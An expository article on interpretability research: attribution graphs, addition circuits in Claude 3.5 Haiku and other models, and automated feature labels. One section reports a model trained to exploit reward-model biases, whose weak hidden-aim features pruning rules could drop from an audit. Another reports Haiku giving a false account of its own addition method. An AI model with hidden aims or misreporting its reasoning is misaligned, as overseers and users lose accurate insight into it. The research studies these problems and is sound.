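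| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The strictest cut-off gets more than half the completeness from 27 nodes, while going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.04 to completeness. Nothing special happens at the default cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues call their cut-offs arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret.

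This prompt is fairly simple. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, far more than anyone can take in at once.

### From the graph to a paragraph

Researchers next group features that play a similar role into supernodes by hand, and give each group a single name. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

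Some grouping is unavoidable because features are often narrower than the factor a person would want to name. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. "Features that promote the word 'during'" is an accurate name for a group, but no single feature in the network's replacement corresponds to it.

Finally, the researchers choose which groups to show. They usually leave out features that do a necessary but obvious job, such as registering that a prompt is about mathematics. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams account for. A completeness of 0.70 therefore applies only to the pruned graph, and the coverage of any diagram or paragraph drawn from it is unknown.

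The final summary for the pregnant patient lists five inputs: pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver results. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The summary also lists alternative diagnoses, mainly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, and two signs that would support preeclampsia: visual problems and protein in the urine. These two signs were the model's most likely answers.

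Lindsey and colleagues call this "only a partial account". The summary leaves out many other active features for medical concepts and symptoms, including many that seemed less relevant to the diagnosis. It also leaves out the patient's nausea. Nausea may have had little influence, or the researchers may have found no clear group of features for it, but a reader can't tell which from the summary.

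A shorter version would lose more. "It asked about her vision because her symptoms suggested preeclampsia" is accurate, but it leaves out the rival diagnoses, and most readers would probably assume that all the symptoms counted about equally.

The researchers tested their account by inhibiting the preeclampsia features. Features for the associated symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in disorders of the bile ducts. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the original answer. The changed answer is stronger evidence than the changes in the other features, because the experimental method guarantees some direct effects between features. The experiment doesn't measure how much the unnamed features contributed.

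Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. For most prompts, they had no satisfactory graph to base a short account on.

### What fixed attention patterns hid

Some omissions don't depend on where the cut-off lies. Because the original method fixes attention patterns, its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku answers "B" when a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended and option B is 1945. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show why the model copied that letter rather than the A.

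Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Attention layers consist of many units called heads. For each pair of positions, a head calculates a score that helps to decide how much information to move from one (the key) to the other (the query). If the query position has features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key position has features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score is

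Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ), plus bias and error terms,

where W is a table of weights belonging to the head. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributed to the score.

In the multiple-choice case, the important heads were drawn to features for "correct answer", which were active on 1945. When the researchers suppressed these features there and activated them on another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. We can now say briefly that the model found the option it had internally marked as correct. It is still unclear how it came to mark 1945 as correct, because error terms hide some of the inputs.

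Kamath and colleagues used this method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when a user asks whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the user asks whether it is red. They found that some heads respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others when they don't. They had expected the model to first recall that bananas are yellow and then compare the colours, but found no clear evidence of that. Features on the word "banana" strongly influenced what followed in both cases, so a list of influential single factors would include the banana whether the answer was yes or no. The answer depended on whether the colour and the fruit matched, which isn't a property of either feature alone.

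Explanations of attention scores can also be too long. If a hundred features are active at each of two positions, a single head's score involves 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues list the largest pairs, but how much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores for all the others, and they have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head did not attend elsewhere. They also had to give up simply adding effects through the MLP layers, which transcoders make possible.

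Others are also trying to close this gap. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how models work internally, now offers graphs that have separate nodes for parts of the attention computation. The graphs use a method from the OpenMOSS project and are available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### Backups, joint causes and silent features

Influence scores describe what happened on one run and don't directly show what would have happened if a factor had been missing. Suppose a feature is active only when its total input exceeds a threshold, and two earlier features each supply 6 units, for a total of 12. The graph gives each half the credit. If the threshold is 10, both are necessary, because removing either one makes the feature inactive. If the threshold is 5, either one alone is enough to keep it active, though more weakly. These are very different explanations, but the edges into the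 feature are the same in both cases.

Real networks seem to have backups that are even harder to see. Haiku completes a passage about visiting Aunt Sally by repeating "Sally" after a later "Aunt". To stop it, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the input to about 3 to 10 per cent of the attention heads. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it instead. An analysis of the original run would give these later heads little or no credit, even though they help to explain why the answer is so hard to change.

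A feature can also affect the output by being inactive. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it talks to a user, and a familiar name suppresses them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers partly because these features are suppressed. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so the researchers found the suppressed ones by comparing the prompt with one about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin.

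### Three factors out of a hundred

A short list of factors can cover more of the total influence when that influence is concentrated in a few of them. The table below shows three ways influence could be spread across a hundred factors that act in parallel.

| How influence is distributed | Coverage of the top three | Factors needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has half the influence of the one before | 87.5% | 3 |
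| The second has half the influence of the first, the third a third, and so on | 35% | 36 |
| All factors have equal influence | 3% | 80 |

A sentence that names three factors looks the same in all three cases. In the first, it is close to a full explanation. In the last, the three factors did contribute, but there are no main reasons, so a reader who takes them for the main ones is badly mistaken.

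Grouping factors can change these figures without changing the computation. If the hundred equal factors fall into groups of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the three largest groups cover 90 per cent. Supernodes make short descriptions possible in this way. Grouping can be reasonable, as with the three features for "Digital", but it makes the names less specific.

Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. The joint review describes a similar case from Goodfire, which studied how the older model GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the continuation should be greater than 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only for starting years close to 1711, and others promoted them whatever the year was. One promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help. "It chose a later year" describes the result well, but no two or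 three of these features make up a procedure for producing it.

Whether influence is concentrated also depends on the units. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than individual neurons on their measures. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that with a suitable attribution method, neuron circuits can be about as small as feature circuits. So anyone who claims that five factors explain 80 per cent of an answer also has to say what counts as a factor.

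### Who picks the factors

The simplest selection rule is a threshold. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automatic system for describing attribution graphs, by default keeps a neuron only if its contribution exceeds 0.5 per cent of the combined scores of the five most likely next tokens. This rule would keep all of a hundred neurons that contributed 1 per cent each, but none of three hundred that contributed a third of a per cent each, even though together they would account for the entire score. A rule that keeps 80 per cent of the total influence would keep 240 of the three hundred, with no good reason for excluding the other 60.

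A threshold also selects factors by size, but a factor that contributes weakly can still change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had been deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of these biases favored chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and several stronger pathways ran through ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

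A summary of the strongest factors would have been about cooking, but anyone checking whether the model had a hidden aim would have needed to know about the weak factor. The experiment somewhat exaggerates that factor's role if the researchers pushed the features to negative values, as is common in this work, because doing so is a stronger intervention than removing them.

Leaving out background features carries a similar risk. Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding the interesting part of a graph by ignoring features that are active on every prompt of a certain kind, such as those that are active merely because a prompt is about mathematics. But in the model with the hidden aim, the bias features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, so this rule could have removed them too.

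Researchers can override a threshold by marking nodes to keep before pruning, as Lindsey and colleagues did with some key nodes in their published graphs. This can preserve a weak factor that matters, but only if a researcher recognises it first. Preeclampsia, which any doctor would think of, is easier to recognise than a group of features with no obvious medical meaning. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel in such diagnoses, some less clinically sound than others. A hospital would most want to know about the unsound ones, which are probably harder to spot.

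A researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to a language model, GPT-5 mini, for 3 to 61 cents per graph. They tested the system on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of 100 cases, it produced a group of features for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained features for that step but the system missed them, and in the third the graph contained none.

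Human annotators had sorted an average of 34 features per graph into between six and seven groups on 15 graphs. The automatic system, working through the full versions of the same graphs, sorted an average of 208 features into about eight groups. In a further test, a language model read a group's description and tried to pick the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 93 per cent of the time for the automatic groups and 67 per cent for the human groups. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the nine wrong choices are features that the annotator left ungrouped, and an annotator who groups more features leaves fewer similar ones to confuse the model. The test also doesn't measure whether an important group is missing.

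The system's written instructions strongly affect what it leaves out. Patel and colleagues tell it to highlight "the main intent and meaning of the prompt", and to discard groups that concern grammar, the format of the prompt, or anything without a clear connection to the reasoning or the predicted answer. These rules suit a question about state capitals, but medical answers from language models are known to be sensitive to prompt format, as Lindsey and colleagues mention. If the layout of a patient's notes had swayed the diagnosis, rules like these could remove the evidence. The system also did poorly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

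A model that explains its own answer, in the style it learned from its training data, also selects which factors to mention. For the pregnant patient, Haiku wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a critical warning sign. This explanation agrees with the main path in the graph, unlike its account of carrying the 1, which didn't match how it did the addition. But it doesn't mention the rival diagnoses that were also active, or that pregnancy counted for much more than the headache.

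In another case, about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model chose to ask about chest pain. It explained, with good medical reasoning, that chest pain would point to a more acute and possibly life-threatening heart condition. But the features for that condition received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the danger to the patient's life had influenced the model's choice.

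## Two-digit addition: the method a model described and the method found inside it

Nobody could tell whether the model's explanation for asking about chest pain was true. Addition is easier to check, partly because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and plotted which sums activated each feature. Within this small domain, each plot completely describes when its feature is active.

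### How Haiku gets from 36+59 to 95

The attribution graph for 36+59 starts with features for the two numbers. Some respond to a number's last digit, some to the exact number, and some to its approximate size. The computation then splits into parallel paths.

One path estimates the total. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 feed into a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds into a feature for totals near 92. Another path finds only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed into a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds into a feature for totals ending in 5. Late in the network, the two results combine to activate features for totals ending in 95, and the model answers 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last few layers.

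The estimate can be rough. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, only one of them is that close to the estimate. An estimate of 92 leaves the numbers from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. An estimate of 90 would be too far off, because 85 and 95 are equally close to it. Rounding both numbers to the nearest multiple of 5 before adding them is always accurate enough, since each is then off by at most 2 and the total by at most 4.

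This method doesn't need a carried 1, because its estimate of the whole total is already in the nineties. Someone who adds only the tens digits, 3 and 5, gets 8 and has to correct it to 9.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs such as 6 and 9 lookup-table features, because each works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The network needs this intermediate step for a mathematical reason. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold, and if it reads the two numbers directly, each contributes to the input separately. Write u for the contribution of the first number's last digit and v for that of the second. Then

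[u(6) + v(9)] + [u(7) + v(8)] = [u(6) + v(8)] + [u(7) + v(9)].

A feature for "ends in 5" should be active for both 6+9 and 7+8, so both brackets on the left must exceed the threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then exceed it too, which makes the feature wrongly active for 6+8 or 7+9. A feature that is active only for 6 and 9 avoids this problem, and a later feature can combine all the pairs whose total ends in 5.

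The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside plain arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. The model correctly predicted 1995, but when the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In the prompt (4+5)×3, the features for 4+5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but also passed the 9 on to the multiplication.

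### What happened when researchers interfered

To test the graph for 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the "ends in 6" features, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2. But the model output 91, and the researchers advise taking such numerology with "a grain of salt".

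The effects inside the network are more informative. Suppressing either group of last-digit features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including the features for totals near 92. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of 5, roughly as expected if the network still had the total's approximate size but had lost its last digit.

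### Two descriptions of the same length

Haiku's explanation was that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced the answer 95 in that conversation. They found the same set of addition features as when the sum was given alone, so the explanation was about the computation they had studied.

Its reply is 16 words long, counting each equation as one word. This description is also 16 words long:

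"It estimated the total at about 92, separately found the last digit, 5, and combined them."

The carrying reply is partly true. The network combines the 6 and the 9 in a separate step, although the result is "ends in 5" and not 15. But the published graph has no carried 1 and no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. Error terms hide part of the computation, so the graph can't rule them out. Still, the evidence is clearly against the reply and supports every claim in the other description.

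No one has measured the coverage of either description. The true description leaves out the lookup features and a third path, which estimates the total with medium precision. Anthropic's summary for general readers also leaves out the third path. In the smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition, so any sentence will omit nearly all of them. The carrying reply would also get some credit for coverage, since the last digits it mentions did contribute. A high coverage score therefore wouldn't show that the rest of the reply was false.

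A good description should also predict what happens when someone interferes with the network. The answer 98 doesn't favour the true description, because ordinary carrying could produce it too. If suppressing "ends in 6" makes the network add 9 and 9 in the ones column, carrying the 1 gives 98. The change from 1995 to 1998 doesn't favour the true description either, because 6+9 and 9+9 both produce a carry. And if we take the estimate of 92 literally, the true description predicts 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the unchanged tens digit, 9, to other signals about the total's size, which the description doesn't mention.

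The internal effects favour the true description. In column addition, the tens depend on the ones, so if the model used this method, suppressing the last-digit path should have disturbed the rest of the calculation, but it mostly didn't. Column addition also wouldn't involve a feature that responds to numbers near 59, since 59 and 60 have different tens digits, yet suppressing features of this kind weakened the features for the answer.

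A more decisive experiment would replace 6 and 9 with a pair that produces no carry, such as 1 and 2. The carrying method would then give 83, while a method that combines an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

### Why the model said it carried

A true description fits into the same number of words, so length alone can't explain why the model gave a false one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations that usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until it predicted the right answers, regardless of the method that resulted. No text in the training data described the resulting method, so the model had no true explanation to imitate.

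This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it. Anthropic's summary says only that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning. If the explanation is right, training a model on accurate accounts of its own computations should reduce the mismatch.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has given the answer. By then, the conversation contains 36, 59 and 95, which is all anyone needs to write out the column method. The later computation might not use the features that produced 95, or it might use them without mentioning them, and we can't tell which from the wording of the reply. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe doesn't settle this either, because it traces how the model produced the answer 95, not how it produced the words "carried the 1".

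### Justifying an answer and reporting its cause

One defence of the carrying reply is that it was meant to give reasons for the answer, not to report on the network. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons rather than a trace of activations. People also answer such questions with reasons, because they have no access to the workings of their own brains.

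But the true description doesn't mention activations either. Like the carrying reply, it describes a method in terms a person might use. If someone worked out 36+59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, and then claimed to have carried, we would call the claim false without knowing anything about neurons. The researchers also asked the model how it got its answer, and "I added the ones" sounds like a report of what it did.

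The reply is a good justification because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95. It would have been useful and true for the model to say, "You can check this by adding the ones and carrying the 1."

Another defence of the model's reply is that carrying computes the right function, so in Marr's terms the reply is correct about what the network computes and wrong only about the procedure. This is fair as long as the model adds correctly, but someone who believed the reply would expect the model to add long numbers as reliably as short ones. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested did poorly as the numbers got longer.

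Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9 per cent of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent for GPT-5, all models from 2025. In the first, the model misaligned the two numbers. In the second, a close-carry error, it carried when two digits added up to 9, or failed to carry when they added up to 10.

Close-carry errors behaved largely as if each close carry had the same independent chance p of going wrong. The chance of getting all n of them right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5 per cent, a sum with one close carry would have no such errors 95 per cent of the time, and a sum with ten only about 60 per cent. In the school method, 4+5 is no harder than 4+2, since neither produces a carry, but it would be much harder for a model that judged carries from a rough sense of size. The errors are consistent with the model working this way, but they don't establish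 that it did.

### Heuristics, rotations and digits

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also summed up their findings on addition in other models in a few words. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they called the method used by four open models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons each follow a simple rule and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For the subtraction 226−68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. No single rule determines the answer, but 158 fits more of the rules than any other number.

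To find the parts that matter, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the values of one layer or attention head at a time with those from a different sum, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then tested the important parts together by replacing everything else with its average value. The parts they kept preserved 96 per cent of the correct answer's score, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They call this figure faithfulness, but it measures coverage. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough. For Llama 3 8B, they matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a rule. A match required only enough overlap between the inputs that most activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule, so the rules are approximate.

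Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of two-digit sums right. They found that an activation for the number a is close to a fixed linear combination of

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, and the position repeats every T numbers. These circles and the straight line for a itself form a generalised helix. To add 36 and 59 on a circle of ten, the model would start at 6, move 9 places round and arrive at 5. On a circle of a hundred, it would start at 36, move 59 places and arrive at 95.

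To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted an activation for the right one and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the original activation, by 7.21 with the helix, which uses only nine numbers, and by 6.13 with the directions in which activations vary most. The helix therefore captured more of what mattered for addition than those directions did.

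The claim that the model represents numbers on a helix has better support than the claim that it adds by rotating the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix for each number and the helix for the total, but couldn't isolate the step that gets from the numbers to the total. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but say rotation may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the total also explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

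In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe models as adding digit by digit. They looked for neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds in three-digit sums. To test whether these neurons controlled a digit, they copied the neurons' values from one sum into another. For example, they ran 347 + 231 = 578 with the units neurons' values from 261 + 512 = 773. If the neurons control only the units, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often such a swap changed the model's answer to exactly the predicted one.

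| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

There are seven ways to replace one or more digits of the first answer with those of the second, so these rates are far from accidental. But in most cases the swap failed at least about half the time, even with the best of several cut-offs for choosing neurons. The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, together they contained about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer studied.

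Someone who reads that a model adds "digit by digit" will probably imagine the school method, including carrying. Baeumel and colleagues tested carrying separately in Llama 3 8B. They again started from 347+231, but took the units neurons' activations from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry. The probability of 572 increased much more than that of 582, the answer expected if those neurons had passed on the carry. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

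This is close to the experiment that would be decisive for Haiku, and its result is evidence against column addition in Llama. The result doesn't support a precise estimate of the total either, because 582 is closer to 578 than 572 is. Separate circuits for each digit explain the result better.

### Sums in symbols, text and code

Researchers found most of these mechanisms in bare sums such as "36+59=". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same neurons when the sum is in a word problem or a line of Python code. They studied three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and ranked the important neurons separately for each format.

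Many of the highest-ranked neurons were the same in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, the correct answer kept nearly all of its score when the researchers kept 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and set every other late-layer neuron to its average value. They left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so this doesn't mean that the shared neurons can add on their own.

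Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the values of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a circuit shared across formats, not from the use of different circuits. The experiment shows that these neurons carry usable information about the answer in each format. But the successful run had already computed the right answer to the same problem, so copying its values doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run.

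The shared neurons don't always follow the same rules, either. In Llama 3 8B, 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons fitted exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. For addition, it is fair to say that the model uses the same neurons in text and code, but less certain that it does the same thing with them.

### Which accounts can be true together

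Many of these accounts seem to describe the same neurons in different ways. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even totals in the units group, and one for totals from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Both would also count as heuristics. The researchers suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of the digit circuits, though they looked at only a small sample of neurons.

Rotations and heuristics overlap too. A neuron that responds to every total ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity repeats every ten numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the important addition neurons in Llama fall into groups by the period at which their activity repeats. The same periodic patterns also steered Llama's answers to questions about cyclic concepts, where counting returns to the start.

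Ameisen and colleagues compared the features they found in Haiku with both accounts. Several work like Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and the paths for size and last digit resemble low- and high-precision versions of the rotation method. But rotation doesn't account for Haiku's features for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, because these don't repeat at regular intervals.

Researchers disagree about whether the method is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say that models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation, Kantamneni and Tegmark call rotation an algorithm, and Baeumel and colleagues consider the process far more organised than earlier work suggested. The disagreement is partly about what "algorithm" means. A more substantial question is whether a model computes the rotated helix or whether many separate rules produce activations that happen to lie on it. To answer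 it, researchers would need to find the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

Some evidence from an older model suggests that a rough estimate comes before the exact answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the final output step of GPT-NeoX-20B to its intermediate layers to see what the model would have answered at each stage. On larger sums, the approximate size of the total appeared around layer 28 of 44. The correct answer began to emerge around layers 35 to 40 and became the top choice only in the last layer. This matches the estimating half of the account of Haiku, but the experiment didn't look for a separate last-digit path.

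Even so, a one-sentence description of how a model adds may not be true of every model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in how they use them. For models trained from scratch on sums with single-token answers, several strategies work, and the learned representations depend on the training procedure.

### Do models carry at all?

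None of these accounts includes the school method of adding from right to left and carrying a 1. But a network must account for carries somehow, or it would get sums like 36+59 wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that, because carrying is essential to the standard algorithm, it is unclear whether the circuits found so far are the ones that actually perform the addition. It cites earlier research by Yan in which a simple classifier could detect information about carries in a model's activations, though that research didn't show that the model used the information.

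*The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carries from mistakes. Suppose the digits in one column add up to 7 and the carry from the previous column is 1, so the correct digit is 8. If the model writes 7, it behaved as if the carry were 0, and if it writes 9, as if the carry were 2. In the model's activations, these mistakes lie close to the boundary between neighbouring digits, while other mistakes are scattered more widely. This suggests that something like a carry affects the answer. But the inference assumes that the model added the column's digits correctly, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at the carry.

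Networks can learn an explicit carry when their training favors it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication in a suitable format, that represents the incoming carry as a position on a ring. On this view, large language models don't carry systematically because their training data never required it. If the small model also uses that position to calculate the next digit, then "it carried the 1" could accurately describe what it does.

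## One-sentence labels for single features, and what happens when they are combined

For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. But most features respond to ordinary text, and nobody can run a model on every possible text. There are also far too many features for people to study one by one. So researchers usually show a language model a sample of the texts that activate a feature and have it write a label, a phrase or sentence describing what the feature responds to.

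### How one model writes a label and another tests it

An early version of this method described neurons in image networks. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected the 15 images that most activated a neuron and marked the active regions, E. Their system, MILAN, then looked for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d|E) − λ log p(d).

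Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron, and λ sets how much p(d) counts. Subtracting p(d) discourages generic descriptions. For example, people described one neuron as "text", which was accurate but omitted that the neuron responded specifically to text on screens. On four networks, MILAN's agreement with human labels was 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. These scores don't show whether the labels were true of the neurons, because the people had seen only the same 15 images.

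Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found a way to score labels without human ones. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out the steps in *Automated Interpretability*:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show them to a larger model, GPT-4, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and have it write a short explanation.
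3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some text without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are useless.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work reports just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718, although the search optimized for that same score.

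Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey what has replaced this method. Researchers have largely moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. Many tests now use yes-or-no predictions instead of numerical ones. In detection, for example, a model uses the label to predict whether a text would activate the feature. Other tests compare the feature's activity on texts that fit the label and texts that don't, or alter the feature and check whether the model's output changes as the label suggests. Labelling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

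Newer systems also draw on a wider range of texts than the top 20. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Two models from different companies write the labels, and each tests the other's labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits labels to 20 words and has a model guess how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature.

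### Too broad and too narrow

A label can cover inputs that don't activate the feature, or miss inputs that do. Precision is the share of inputs covered by the label that activate the feature. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that the label covers.

Suppose a feature responds to tennis. In a million tokens of text, it is active on 1,000, of which 800 are in match reports and 200 are in articles about rackets and coaching. Its label is "reports of sports matches", which covers the 800 tokens about tennis matches and another 800 about other sports. The label's precision is 800/1,600 = 0.5 because it is too broad and includes the other sports. Its recall is 800/1,000 = 0.8 because it is also too narrow and leaves out rackets and coaching. The label "tennis" would be shorter and would correct both errors.

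The first error would barely affect the score on a common kind of test, which uses, say, 100 tokens that activate the feature and 100 random tokens that don't. The label covers about 80 of the active tokens. It covers only 800 of the 999,000 inactive tokens in ordinary text, so it probably covers none of the 100 random ones. If so, it has perfect precision on the test and gets 90 per cent of the answers right, although half of the tokens it covers in ordinary text don't activate the feature.

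Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed that the correlation score had the same weakness. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001", the label's precision is 0.5. But few random texts contain "2001", so the label will probably still get a perfect score. To find errors that random texts miss, they had a model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and they searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron. For 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8, the average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also on a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher original scores didn't tend to have better precision and recall.

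Labels for autoencoder features are also wrong in both ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85 and average recall of 0.64. The paper's explanation is that the labels mainly reflect the strongest activations and miss weaker ones.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label that is too broad. A feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to the programming language Dart, but its label on Neuronpedia was about coding and web development in general. A text written to fit that label, about a button on a web page, didn't activate the feature at all, while a text written from a label that named Dart and some of its libraries activated it more strongly than any example on record.

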